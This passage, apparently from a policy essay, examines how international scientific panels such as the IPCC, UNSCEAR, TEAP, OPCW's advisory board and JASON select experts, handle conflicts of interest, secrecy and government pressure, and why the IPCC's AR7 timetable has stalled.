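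UNSCEAR's checks are harder to judge from outside. Synodos, a Japanese online magazine, reports that every researcher who worked on one of the committee's Fukushima reports passed a conflict check, and that Japanese researchers assisted the lead expert group but were not members of it. But Keith Baverstock, a former WHO radiation specialist, complained in BCCJ Acumen (2015) that the committee should have published its experts' CVs and any potential conflicts. Both may be right, since a private check can be thorough and still not convince people who distrust those doing it.

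Conflict-of-interest forms cover individuals, so they also cannot protect UNSCEAR from the influence of its host, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). In June 2025 the committee complained that UNEP, which provides its staff, seemed to want it to support UNEP's own work. OIOS's *Audit of United Nations Environment Programme secretariat functions* (2026), by the UN's internal auditors, found that nobody had properly defined the two bodies' roles. Four of the secretariat's eight posts were vacant in March 2026, and the committee had to postpone its session that May.

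There is little public evidence of how well any of these policies work. In March 2013 the IPCC's committee reviewed the forms of all 45 members of its two bureaus and found no conflict, according to a report posted by the IPCC (2018). Some committee members had earlier worried that the forms contained too little information. Outsiders cannot check the forms, which the IPCC keeps confidential and destroys five years after the assessment cycle ends.

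### Three candidates for one panel

Suppose a panel has to judge whether a common flame retardant harms young children, and there are three candidates. Henrik is a toxicologist at the company that makes the chemical. Clara has published an article calling for a ban and sits, unpaid, on the board of a campaign group. Amina runs a ministry's laboratory in a country with a flame-retardant factory, and her minister has told her that the panel must not find anything that would close the factory.

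Henrik has to declare his salary and any shares or patents on the form. He could sell the shares, but he would still work for the company. He could hardly stay out of every discussion of the panel's only subject. IPBES would have to exclude him. The IPCC could keep him if nobody else had his knowledge of the chemical, and the WHO could let him answer questions but not vote.

Clara has to disclose her seat on the board. Her opinion counts as a bias, so the panel can accept her and look for someone who doubts that a ban is needed. If the campaign group paid her, she would also have a financial interest. Some readers may suspect that Clara is less open to evidence than Henrik, but the IPCC and IPBES deliberately do not assess whether a person can be objective despite an interest. This means that they don't have to judge character, and that Henrik cannot keep his seat by being honest.

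Amina owns nothing that a ban would affect. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure Form* (2024) includes a question about official functions in a government agency, which she would have to consider, but so would hundreds of scientists whose ministers don't interfere with them. Under the guidance, she should also declare an employer's interests if they could unduly influence her. But neither the IPCC's form nor the IPBES form has a question about whether an expert has been given instructions. The WHO forbids her to accept the minister's order, but it will learn of the order only if she reports it, and she could lose the laboratory for doing so.

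The IPCC and IPBES each have one rule aimed at officials, under which people who helped write a text should avoid approving it on behalf of a government. That would keep Amina out of her country's delegation at the approval session but would not stop her from softening the draft.

Conflict-of-interest rules often do not cover governments' own representatives. The Convention on Biological Diversity (2019) applies its conflict procedure to experts nominated by states for technical groups, but not to state representatives in meetings. The IPCC's policy also covers authors, bureau members and support staff, but not the delegates who approve the summary. Companies have used this gap. Hughes recounts that at the 1995 approval session, people saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, dealing with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to delay the meeting. The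 IPCC then restricted interventions by non-governmental organisations, but delegates still do not have to declare contact with lobbyists.

Most of these rules therefore detect financial interests better than government instructions, partly because a salary or a patent leaves a record and a minister's phone call may not, and partly because governments adopt the rules and few want to declare what they tell their own staff. Human rights bodies have gone a little further. A United Nations paper (2020) includes a recommendation that states avoid nominating people with political functions to the committees that monitor human rights treaties. This might exclude the minister's political adviser but probably not Amina, whose job is technical.

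A panel could ask each member whether her employer can punish her for a finding, and whether any official has discussed with her what the panel should conclude. Colleagues would then know from the start which members were vulnerable to pressure. The panel could also ask employers to promise in writing not to interfere. An authoritarian government would probably sign and then privately pressure its scientists anyway, but a scientist who later revealed the pressure could point to a broken promise.

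### The search for the origin of Covid-19

In January 2021, 17 international and 17 Chinese experts began a four-week joint study in Wuhan, the city where doctors first identified Covid-19. The WHO and China had negotiated terms of reference that required both to agree on the international members. The team's report, published that March, rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely" and spread to people through an intermediate animal host "likely to very likely". On the day of its release, Tedros, the WHO's director-general, said the team had not examined the laboratory hypothesis extensively enough. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States and Britain, complained about delays and missing data.

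Much of the criticism concerned Peter Daszak, a zoologist on the international side. His organisation, EcoHealth Alliance, had passed American grant money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology and studied bat coronaviruses with its scientists. A laboratory accident there could have ruined the organisation, so he had a conflict under any of the definitions above. His connection was public, but disclosing it did not remove the conflict. He needed to stay out of the laboratory question, but he joined the team's visit to the institute.

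Replacing Daszak would not have solved the larger problem of the Chinese members' dependence on their government. Many of them worked for state institutions, and the Associated Press had reported in December 2020 that Chinese scientists needed government approval to publish research on the virus's origin. Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international side, later told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had at first wanted no mention of a laboratory accident. He said they agreed to include one on condition that the report did not recommend specific studies of it. A declaration of shares and grants would not have revealed any of this. The team may have been right about the virus, but readers could not tell how much of the rating came from evidence and how much from bargaining.

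The other failure, which involved no government veto, occurred in the Covid-19 commission that the medical journal The Lancet had set up under the economist Jeffrey Sachs. In 2020 Daszak began leading the commission's task force on the virus's origin. He withdrew from that work in June 2021, as critics pressed the journal about his ties to Wuhan. Sachs disbanded the task force in September because several other members had also worked with EcoHealth Alliance.

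A chair can correct a mistake like this without a vote, but the same freedom had allowed the mistake. Sachs was not neutral either. He later argued publicly that the virus had probably come out of laboratory research, and members of the task force could reasonably wonder whether his opinion had affected their dismissal. Under the IPCC's definitions, his opinion was at most a bias, while the members had possible conflicts of interest. The usual remedy for a bias is to include a colleague who disagrees, but that does not help much when the biased person can dissolve the group. The former members published their own review in 2022 and favoured a natural origin.

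The WHO selected experts differently for its next attempt, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens. It opened a call for applications in August 2021, and more than 700 people applied. Members had to declare their interests and serve in a personal capacity. In October the WHO named 26 proposed members and gave the public two weeks to comment before finalizing the appointments. China could not reject anyone, although one proposed member was Chinese. Six had been on the international side of the joint study, so they brought useful knowledge but also had to reassess their own conclusions.

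Members could also disagree in print. In the group's preliminary report of 2022, three members, from Brazil, China and Russia, recorded their opposition to further study of the laboratory hypothesis, but the other members recommended it anyway. Under the rules of the joint study, the Chinese side could have blocked that recommendation. By June 2025 the group thought that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the data the group had requested. Better rules for choosing members had removed the veto over the text, but the group still had no power to obtain the data it needed.

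### The panel on chemicals, waste and pollution

Governments created a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in June 2025, and its plenary first met in Geneva in February 2026. People were arguing about industry's influence on it well before then. In 2022 the UN Environment Assembly had asked negotiators to design a body that could both address conflicts of interest and protect commercially sensitive information, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Procedures for Addressing Conflicts of Interest* (2023). These two requests are in tension because the companies that profit from selling a chemical also hold much of the unpublished data on its toxicity.

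A draft policy published by UNEP in 2023 closely follows those of the IPCC and IPBES. It provides for a conflict committee and uses general principles instead of a list of forbidden interests. The Center for International Environmental Law and IPEN, a network of groups working against toxic pollution, wanted stricter rules. Before the third round of talks, they asked governments to protect the process from the chemical, fossil fuel and plastics industries. Stockholm University's *Upholding integrity at the UN's Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals and Waste* summarises a study proposing that people with conflicts serve only as observers and that independent auditors check whether the panel follows its own rules.

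Under that proposal, Henrik could explain his company's tests but could not help write the conclusion. Industry's defenders can object that the panel would depend on his data while treating him as a suspect, and that he might stop volunteering what he knows. This is a real drawback, but a panel can still ask him for the data, and the IPCC's exception offers a compromise for the few people it cannot replace. The auditors seem the more valuable half of the proposal because they could read confidential forms without publishing them, which would address the complaint that a panel's leaders are judging their friends.

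The proposal deals less well with Amina's case. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, governments designate the experts who review each chemical, and those experts must declare their interests. Its *Declaration of conflicts of interest* aims for an assessment free of "direct or indirect pressures", which should include pressure from a minister, but the only interests it names are financial. A government that owns a chemical plant, or collects a large part of its taxes from one, has much the same stake as Henrik's employer. If the new panel's rules focus on employment by companies, such a government can nominate a scientist from its own laboratory who has nothing to declare.

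### The argument from nomination to bias

Critics of government nomination often go straight from who nominated the members to what the members found. The argument needs five premises:

1. Governments can keep qualified scientists off the list of candidates.
2. Some governments do so because they expect unwelcome findings.
3. Enough of the candidates they prefer win seats to change the panel's balance.
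4. Members' loyalties or sympathies affect how they read the evidence.
5. Colleagues and outside reviewers do not correct the result.

Governments can leave experts out of their nominations. Whether they do so to avoid unwelcome findings is less certain, because the evidence is mostly complaints from scientists in some developing countries. A list can also become lopsided without that motive if a ministry nominates mainly people it already funds. According to *The Order of Scientific Assessment*, officials knew many of Britain's early IPCC nominees through government-funded research.

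Nominating candidates gives a government little control over who gets a seat on the IPCC. Scientists on the bureau make the choice, other nominators can supply names that governments leave out, and governments want different things. An oil exporter and a low-lying island state would slant a chapter in opposite directions if they could. This protection fails when the governments that matter share an interest, as nuclear-armed states might on the effects of their weapons. It hardly exists in UNSCEAR, where a government's candidate automatically gets the seat.

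It is harder to show that members' loyalties change their conclusions. When IPPNW (2014), the international physicians' group, attacked UNSCEAR's Fukushima assessment, it pointed to the delegates' home countries, but nationality cannot show whether loyalty affected the findings. Baverstock more usefully objected that UNSCEAR had used the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's figures for the radioactivity released, which he said were by far the lowest of several estimates. The lowest estimate might be the best one, but anyone with the training can check it against measurements of air and soil. UNSCEAR (2015) added a commentary on its critics' main themes to an update of the report.

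The IPCC has a good way to correct slanted passages. Its authors must respond to every review comment, and their responses are documented, so a slanted passage has to survive criticism from reviewers the author's government did not choose. Hughes goes further and argues that the long reports reflect the research fields that produce them, while the political forces within the panel show in the outlines and summaries. If she is right, governments influence the IPCC more by editing than by nominating. However, her evidence comes from interviews and observation, and she did not compare authors by who nominated them.

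The argument also applies to academies, chairs and UN officials, because they have preferences too. Sachs's task force is an example. But a ministry often has a direct stake in the finding and may also employ the scientist, which an academy seldom does. So the argument is weak against the IPCC's authors and much stronger against state delegations. It is strongest where one government can influence all three of the choice of experts, the data and the text, as China could in 2021.

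The IPCC could make the question easier to settle by publishing who nominated each author, as it already does for its scoping meetings. Researchers could then check whether chapters with more government nominees draw different complaints from reviewers. The American authors already provide a rough test, because universities now nominate them instead of their government. If their chapters show no change, that would be only modest evidence against the argument, since some of the authors are the same people as before.

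## Experts from industry, classified programmes and security agencies

Some research on catastrophic hazards never reaches a university, so a panel whose members are all fully independent may still lack the knowledge it most needs. Weapons laboratories and military planners know most about nuclear arsenals, likely targets and the effects of explosions on cities. Defence laboratories study dangerous pathogens to protect people from them, and publish only part of this work. AI companies test their models before release and decide which results to make public. Space agencies work out how to deflect an asteroid.

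A panel could learn about asteroid deflection much more easily than about nuclear targeting, because no nuclear-armed state will show its target list to a rival. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, and scientists published the results, so a panel would mainly have to persuade space agencies to lend it their engineers.

### Secrecy, permission and citation rules

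Lucía Ferreira cannot estimate lost harvests without a figure for the smoke in the upper atmosphere. A physicist at a government weapons laboratory may have calculated one in a classified study, but secrecy law forbids him to tell her the result. He can still join her panel and discuss published research on city fires if the director of his laboratory permits it. Even if the government then declassifies the figure and sends it to the panel in a letter, Ferreira cannot use it where the panel's rules allow authors to cite only published work.

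The panel's founders can write the citation rule themselves, whereas only the government can lift the secrecy and only the director can release the physicist. The IPCC's rule is fairly flexible. Its authors may use company and government reports that no journal has reviewed, provided that the IPCC's reviewers can obtain them. This helps with an engineering report that a company is willing to share, but not with a document that reviewers are not allowed to see. The condition is reasonable, because readers who cannot check a source have to trust the people who read it.

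An employment contract can silence a company researcher almost as effectively as secrecy law. But the company can waive the contract whenever it wants, including for results that make its products look safe.

### Industry engineers on the ozone panel

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that requires governments to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To set deadlines, governments had to know how soon factories could replace each chemical in refrigerators, foams and solvents, and at what cost. The companies that made and used the chemicals had much of that knowledge, so the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) includes engineers from industry alongside academics and officials.

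The panel's current rules, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8*, date from 2012. Governments nominate its 18 to 22 members through their focal points, and the treaty's member states appoint them for up to four years at a time. Committees of about 20 people study particular uses of the chemicals. Their co-chairs appoint the other committee members and may suggest names for governments to nominate. Current government representatives under the treaty may not serve, and members accept no instructions from governments, companies or campaign groups.

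The panel also tells governments which specialists it lacks. The Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP expertise required* (2026) lists the expertise needed, based partly on what the panel will lose when members' terms expire at the end of the year. A focal point with such a list knows which industries to ask, so a panel covering several hazards could usefully issue one too.

Members declare their interests every year. Marta Pizano, a consultant in Colombia who co-chairs the panel, has declared that she often works for the agencies that carry out the treaty's projects and that she has been involved with users of methyl bromide, a pesticide that the treaty controls. A member may keep an interest confidential to protect national security or commercial secrets, but must then say that they are withholding something and leave all discussions of related topics.

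An engineer on the ozone panel whose employer is secretly developing a new refrigerant can keep the project secret, but she has to leave the room when the panel discusses refrigerants of that kind. She may know more about them than anyone else there, but the panel can probably find another engineer because many companies make refrigerators. A panel on nuclear war that adopted the same rule could lose every member with recent knowledge of weapons.

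Rivalry between companies also reduces the risk of relying on industry experts. An engineer whose company sells a substitute has reason to argue that the old chemical can be phased out, while one whose company still depends on the old chemical has reason to point out the substitute's faults. Researchers from competing AI companies could similarly check one another's claims, but they would be less likely to correct a claim that suited the whole industry, such as one that made new regulation seem unnecessary.

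### The chemical weapons board

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning such weapons, openly recruits scientific advisers from defence bodies. Its *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) provide for 25 members from research institutes, universities, chemical companies, and defence and military organisations. Governments nominate candidates, and the director-general appoints the board after consulting the member states. They serve in a personal capacity for a three-year term, renewable once.

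The OPCW's *Call for Nominations to the Scientific Advisory Board* (2024) invited each government to put forward up to two people for that year's vacancies. It encouraged governments to pass the invitation on to industry and universities, and listed the skills the OPCW wanted, from forensic science to artificial intelligence. Every nominee needed the endorsement of the country's mission in The Hague or of its national office for the treaty, so a government could block a company chemist it disliked. But the board's members can suggest her for one of its temporary working groups, to which the director-general may appoint people whom no government has nominated. The board must attach a group's report, unchanged, to its own annual report.

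The board meets in closed session, and each member signs a secrecy agreement with the director-general. Members can therefore read confidential documents that the OPCW holds, but the agreement does not oblige any government to share information from its own laboratories. A defence scientist's experience may still be useful to the board. Dr Govan, who joined in January 2020, worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and had been the senior scientific adviser for the clean-up after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, according to the UK government. He could advise on what makes a clean-up succeed without revealing his laboratory's secret work.

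### JASON and the clearance of outsiders

The American advisory group JASON gives university scientists access to classified information instead of recruiting people who already have it. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes 30 to 40 scientists, mostly academics and all with top-secret clearances, who spent six weeks each summer answering questions from government agencies. Half to three-quarters of their studies were classified.

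JASON's members argue that secret research goes wrong more easily because small groups of government scientists do it in isolation and cannot send it out for ordinary peer review. They provided an outside check when they reviewed the army's plan for an electrically powered gun. The gun could outshoot conventional artillery, but they found no realistic way to make it small enough for a tank, and the Pentagon ended the programme. A panel that relies on secret work by government laboratories would need a similar check.

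JASON's leaders choose its members. The Federation of American Scientists (2020) argues that this keeps officials from filling the group with political allies. When the Pentagon's research agency DARPA told JASON to add three people in the early 2000s, JASON refused because the candidates did not meet its standards. It lost DARPA's contract and nearly half its budget, and would have closed if a more senior Pentagon office had not taken over the funding. In 2019 that office dropped JASON too. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) reported that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for American nuclear weapons, then proposed a short contract to keep JASON going until January 2020. JASON was still producing studies for the NNSA in 2026.

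The government also limits JASON's choice of members, because it grants the clearances that scientists need for most of the work. Outsiders cannot check the members' interests either. According to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from an American watchdog group, only the chair and vice-chair acknowledged that they belonged. An international panel could copy JASON's summer sessions and its preference for narrow questions, but not its clearances, since no government would clear a group that included its rivals' scientists.

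### The American study of nuclear war's environmental effects

When the US Congress ordered a study of this subject from the National Academies, it tried to secure access to information by law. The *William M. (Mac) Thornberry National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2021) required the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence to provide the information the study needed, including possible war scenarios and foreign adversaries' capabilities. The Act did not specify who would decide what the study needed. The report had to be unclassified but could have a classified annex.

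The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists its committee's 15 members and their employers. Three worked at Department of Energy laboratories, including Katherine Lundquist at the Livermore weapons laboratory. One worked at MITRE, the non-profit company that manages JASON's contract, and one had retired from the senior civil service. Most of the others were university scientists. Only members with clearances took part in the classified phase, and the published list does not identify them.

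The cleared members examined how to estimate the smoke and other material that nuclear explosions would release. They were to write a secret report and a public summary. The summary would leave out specific war scenarios and take a "parametric approach", showing how results change with the inputs, such as how much more smoke would rise if twice as much fuel burned. The National Academies planned to use the summary where needed in the unclassified phase, which all 15 members could join.

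The final report contains four basic scenarios, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. But the committee did no modelling of its own and did not link any of the four to a particular outcome. It recommended that the NNSA convene experts to write fuller scenarios, and that researchers use military experts' estimates of how much of its arsenal a country would fire (National Academies). The committee thought a country was more likely to fire about half its arsenal than all of it, which some earlier studies had assumed. Four years after Congress ordered officials to share what they knew, scientists without clearances still lacked some of the inputs they needed.

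The NNSA paid for the study, and the committee thanked two people at the agency as key to the study's success. The agency also released the report jointly with the academies, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. These ties do not show that the NNSA influenced the findings, but they give a sceptic reason to ask why the committee left the size of the danger so uncertain.

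In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the historian Ross (2025) finds that scientists' opinions on this danger have long divided by employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies have mostly predicted severe cooling, while those at Los Alamos and Livermore have mostly doubted it. Ross attributes the doubts partly to the laboratories' interest in a nuclear strategy that severe cooling would undermine. That is plausible, but many of the university scientists also hope their work will discourage a first strike, and having a motive does not make either group wrong about how high smoke rises.

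A panel should therefore include scientists from both groups and make them specify which measurement would settle their disagreement. The UN's nuclear-war panel could do this, since its members include Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, who briefed the American committee in 2023, and Georgiy Stenchikov, who co-wrote a 2007 paper predicting catastrophic cooling even with today's smaller arsenals.

### Who can reach these experts

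| Way of choosing | Whom it reaches most easily | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Government nomination | Officials and laboratory staff known to the focal point | Staff of other ministries, and company researchers who criticise policy |
| State delegation | Serving government specialists, whose employer sends them | Critics, and anyone from a state without a seat |
| Academy nomination | Retired officials and senior laboratory scientists | Young company researchers |
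| Chair-selected commission | People in the chair's own field, including small organisations | Defence staff whom the chair has never met |
| Open call | Retired officials, consultants and people who have left a company | Anyone who needs permission to apply |

State delegations are the best at securing the employer's permission, because the government that employs a weapons scientist also appoints her. They do much less to overcome secrecy. An American and a Russian delegate might each know how their own country's weapons would start fires, but neither is allowed to tell the other. Even warning colleagues that a published assumption looks wrong might reveal something, so their governments would probably tell them not to.

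Government nomination can bring in company staff too. Mustafa Babiker of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was among the experts invited to a meeting in December 2024 to help outline the IPCC's next reports. The IPCC lists Saudi Arabia, two observer organisations and its own bureau as his nominators. Jay Koh of the Lightsmith Group, an investment firm, was also invited, and the United States nominated him. Company staff were rare at the meeting, where most of the experts worked for universities, public research institutes or governments. An environment ministry has little reason to know an AI company's safety researchers, and the company would also have to let them serve.

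An academy can find retired officials through its members and past committees, and a chair can phone a former colleague. An open call also allows applications from people nobody on the panel knows, such as an engineer who has just left an AI company. Its entry requirements should allow for careers that produce few publications, unlike those of the UN's nuclear-war panel.

### Bringing closed knowledge into a public report

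A subgroup with security clearances works if one government controls the secrets and trusts all the members, as in the American study. An international panel would need a separate group in each participating country. It could give each group the same question, such as how much smoke would rise from a given number of burning cities, and ask for an answer that leaves out targets and weapon designs.

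If the American group answered two million tonnes and the Chinese group six million, the panel could publish both figures and calculate the harvest loss for each. Ferreira would then know how much the disagreement mattered for food. If the groups had worked separately and agreed, outsiders would have more reason to believe them than if either had answered alone. But governments could agree because they shared an interest in a low figure, so the panel would still need to compare the answers with published research. A government might also refuse to take part, and the panel could do little except report it.

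Former officials are easier to recruit, and no director can forbid them to serve. But secrecy law still binds them, and their knowledge goes out of date. Someone who planned nuclear strikes twenty years ago may understand how planners think but not know which weapons they have now. Some former officials also advise weapons companies, which they should have to disclose like anyone else. Former officials are probably most useful for explaining how institutions behave, such as how an order passes down a chain of command or why a laboratory might delay reporting an accident. Much of this is not secret, but academics seldom see it for themselves.

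To see company data, panel members could sign confidentiality agreements like those that OPCW board members sign. An AI company might let three members read its unpublished safety tests if they promised not to reveal how its models work. The panel should list the tests it wants before it sees any results, because otherwise the company could hand over only the favourable ones. It should also ask every large company for the same tests, and keep the right to publish its conclusions without the companies' consent. Some companies might refuse these terms. Publishing a list of which ones accepted and which refused would put some pressure on them, though less than a law would.

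Hearing evidence in private and publishing the conclusions protects a witness who could lose her job for speaking openly. Readers cannot check her evidence, so the panel should mark any finding that depends on it and say how confident its members would have been without it. According to Ross's notes, the National Academies have done something similar, releasing an abbreviated public version of a restricted report on the risks of nuclear war and terrorism in 2023 and a longer one in 2024.

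Officials may withhold even an unclassified text. In 2026 JASON completed a study, ordered by Congress, of how plutonium ages in American nuclear weapons. The summary, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is marked unclassified, but its title page limits distribution to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and its contractors. A copy provided in July had the whole text blacked out under a legal exemption for an agency's internal deliberations.

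The full summary came out in August. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), JASON had found that ageing did not threaten the existing weapons, which weakened the NNSA's case for making new plutonium cores. The Union opposes the agency's plan, so its account is not neutral, but the blacked-out pages show that the agency withheld the text. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Department of Agriculture had earlier refused, on similar grounds, to release an unclassified JASON report on crop production.

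Before it holds any closed session, a panel should decide who may publish its conclusions. A government that lends secret documents will insist on reading the draft, and it has a legitimate interest in removing any secret included by mistake. The panel could give the government thirty days to identify specific passages to remove, publish the rest on a fixed date, and mark each cut it made at a government's request.

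## How long each way of choosing experts takes

A thirty-day government check of a text for secrets is short compared with the time most panels already take. In 2010, the InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC took less than six months from request to report. The first volume of the IPCC's Seventh Assessment Report will take more than four years.

Panels spend this time finding members, writing a draft and finalising it. Governments then wait for the next report, if there is one. In the table, the figures in brackets are months since the previous date in the row. If a row has no draft date, the figure for the final text covers both writing and approval.

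| Panel | Decision to seek advice | Members named | First full draft | Final text | Next report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, Seventh Assessment | January 2024 | 15 August 2025 (19) | About October 2026 (14) | First volume: April or May 2028, if governments agree (18 to 19) | About 81 months between synthesis reports |
| Academies' review of the IPCC | 10 March 2010 | 28 April 2010 (1.6) | 1 August 2010 (3.1) | 30 August 2010 (1) | None |
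| Pandemic panel | May 2020 | 3 September 2020 (3.5) | – | May 2021 (8) | None |
| Nuclear-war panel | 24 December 2024 | 17 July 2025 (6.7) | – | Due in 2027 (18 to 30) | None planned |
| UN AI panel | August 2025 | 12 February 2026 (5.5) | – | Preliminary report, 1 July 2026 (4.5) | Yearly |
| UNSCEAR, second cancers after radiotherapy | 2019 | Delegations already in place (0) | – | May 2024 (about 60) | Other subjects at its yearly sessions |

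A synthesis report combines the findings of the IPCC's three main volumes. The last one came out in March 2023 and the next is due at the end of 2029, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025), a Hungarian news report.

Choosing the IPCC's authors took a little over five of the 19 months in the table. According to the call for names (IPCC, 2025), governments decided in January 2024 to prepare the report and agreed on its outlines in February 2025. The IPCC issued the call on 7 March, the working groups presented their lists 117 days later, and the IPCC sent governments the names on 15 August (IPCC, 2025). If governments approve the first volume in May 2028, the selection will have taken about a tenth of the 52 months between their decision and that approval.

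Open calls were hardly faster than the IPCC's process. From call to appointment, the nuclear-war panel took 164 days, the AI panel 140 and the IPCC 161. The academies took only 35 days in 2010, and the pandemic panel's co-chairs found their eleven colleagues in about two months. After nominations closed, the IPCC's working groups took 76 days to choose 664 people, while the UN took 138 days to choose 21 members for the nuclear-war panel and 104 days to choose 40 for the AI panel. The IPCC was probably faster at this stage because its elected bureaus were ready to read the CVs. The General Assembly's vote on the AI panel added only eight days.

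Finding members took more than half of the ten months before the AI panel's first report, so a quicker selection would have made a real difference. It would make little difference to the IPCC, whose authors need more than a year to write a first draft and another year and a half to finish the report. Experts review the first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments review the third, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Governments then approve the summary line by line.

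Approval in this wide sense therefore takes far longer than nomination, but governments cause only part of the delay. A panel that didn't need government approval would still need time for expert reviews and for responding to them. The academies went from draft to report in 29 days partly because they gave reviewers five days to comment, which would be reckless for a volume on all of climate science.

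### The dispute over the IPCC's dates

The IPCC's authors are writing without an agreed deadline. Governments failed to set publication dates at six sessions in a row, from Istanbul in January 2024 to Addis Ababa in October 2026.

They disagree about whether all three volumes should be ready for the global stocktake, a five-yearly review of progress towards the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The next one ends at the UN climate summit in late 2028. An IPCC cycle lasts about seven years, so the two schedules do not stay aligned. Bomzan traces the problem to 2017, when the IPCC considered a five-year cycle, a ten-year cycle with an update halfway, and a seven-year cycle with special reports for the stocktakes. Its task group could not agree on any of them.

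At the IPCC's Sofia session in the summer of 2024, most governments wanted the three volumes by mid-2028. According to Civillini (2024), in *IPCC’s input into key UN climate review at risk*, an article for Climate Home News, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and South Africa objected, and Kenya supported them. Joyce Kimutai, who represented Kenya, feared that a rushed report would be neither comprehensive nor robust, and that countries with few resources would struggle to keep up. Adão Soares Barbosa of Timor-Leste asked what the reports were good for if they could not inform the UN's global stocktake. The previous reports had informed the first stocktake in 2023, after which governments agreed for the first time to begin moving away from fossil fuels.

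In Hangzhou in early 2025, governments let work on the UN climate reports go ahead without a deadline (Dawn, *Nations fail to break deadlock on UN climate report timing*). That October in Lima, they rejected a compromise with longer timelines (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 27–30 October 2025*).

The provisional agenda for the next session, in Bangkok in March 2026, left the dates out. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Kenya and others had the subject restored to the agenda, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*. This suggests they were not simply trying to let time run out. But Saudi Arabia also warned that postponing the subject could hold up the budget, so the dispute gave it some leverage.

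Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had told Carbon Brief in April that publication by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026. In Addis Ababa, delegates narrowed seven timetables to four. Under all four, governments would approve the volume on physical science in April or May 2028. The volume on impacts would follow between July 2028 and April 2029, and the one on limiting climate change between September 2028 and July 2029. After 33 months of argument, the four timetables differed by at most ten months for any volume. Skea suspended the session on 16 October without a decision (Varadhan, 2026, *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal*, Reuters).

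Much of the press coverage of these closed meetings relies on the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters attend, so several outlets may be repeating one observer. According to the Bulletin's account of the Addis Ababa meeting, as relayed by Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026), eight countries wanted the second and third volumes in 2029: Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) also names China among those seeking a delay.

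### Inclusion and the 2028 stocktake

Supporters of a later date make a reasonable argument about workload. The IPCC named its authors only in August 2025, and a small government office cannot easily comment on two long drafts at once. India also argues that the IPCC should serve more than one UN review. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, and even the fastest of the four timetables would deliver only the first volume by then. The other two volumes could still reach ministers before the summit.

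But nearly 80 climate-vulnerable countries want the reports in 2028, according to AFP's *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports* (2026). They include the group of least developed countries, whose governments would probably struggle most with a heavy workload. Zambia suggested keeping the 2028 date while avoiding overlapping reviews and giving developing countries more support. This would address much of the concern about inclusion and still deliver the reports in time for the summit.

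As part of that support, delegates discussed paying for two representatives from each developing country instead of one, which the secretariat thought could raise the cost of completing the assessment by up to a quarter, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists will continue work on reports despite deadlock*, which relays Climate Home News. The proposal failed because governments did not agree on the budget or the dates.

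In a letter before the session, ministers from 35 mostly European and small-island countries blamed "entrenched interests". Saudi Arabia has an obvious interest in a stocktake without a new report on cutting emissions. Such an interest explains Kenya's position less well, and a government with a selfish motive can still make a sound argument. But the concern about inclusion supports spacing out the reviews and paying for help more than it supports publishing after the stocktake.

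The deadlock also makes it harder for poorer countries to take part. Some delegates from developing countries and small islands had to leave Addis Ababa to catch flights before the session ended. Zita Sebesvari, a lead author, told AFP that she could not book her flight to Australia for a meeting planned for April, because nobody knew whether the meeting would take place. Authors from developing countries often face stricter visa rules, so they need more notice.

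On 19 October, assessment authors published an open letter, *We will keep working*, with Schleussner (2026) as its contact person. Nearly 120 of the 664 authors had signed, according to UA.News, citing Climate Home News. They promised to continue their work and warned that an assessment published after the decisions it should inform could not serve its purpose. By 1 December the letter had more than 250 signatures. The UN climate summit in Antalya, Turkey, had ended in November without settling the dates either, and governments were due to try again at an online IPCC session from 1 to 3 December.

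Choosing authors differently would not have prevented this dispute, because governments set the calendar, and they left the dates open when they started the assessment. By contrast, the decisions that created the UN's two newer panels called for a report on nuclear war in 2027 and a report on AI every year. A deadline set at the start can still slip, but opponents who want a delay then have to get a decision changed, rather than just block one.

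### A standing roster for fast-moving hazards

An outbreak can grow many times larger before even the fastest of these selections is complete. Suppose a new disease has infected 100 people and cases double every week. After the 35 days that the academies needed to choose their committee, there would be 3,200 cases. If the doubling continued for the 140 days that the AI panel's selection took, there would be more than 100 million, so by then the disease would have either spread through whole countries or been stopped.

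Other hazards allow more time. A nuclear war could be over in a day, but it would affect harvests for years. A country that imports grain could use Lucía Ferreira's estimate if it arrived before the next planting season. New AI models appear every few months, so a report that takes three years to write would mostly describe systems that people no longer use.

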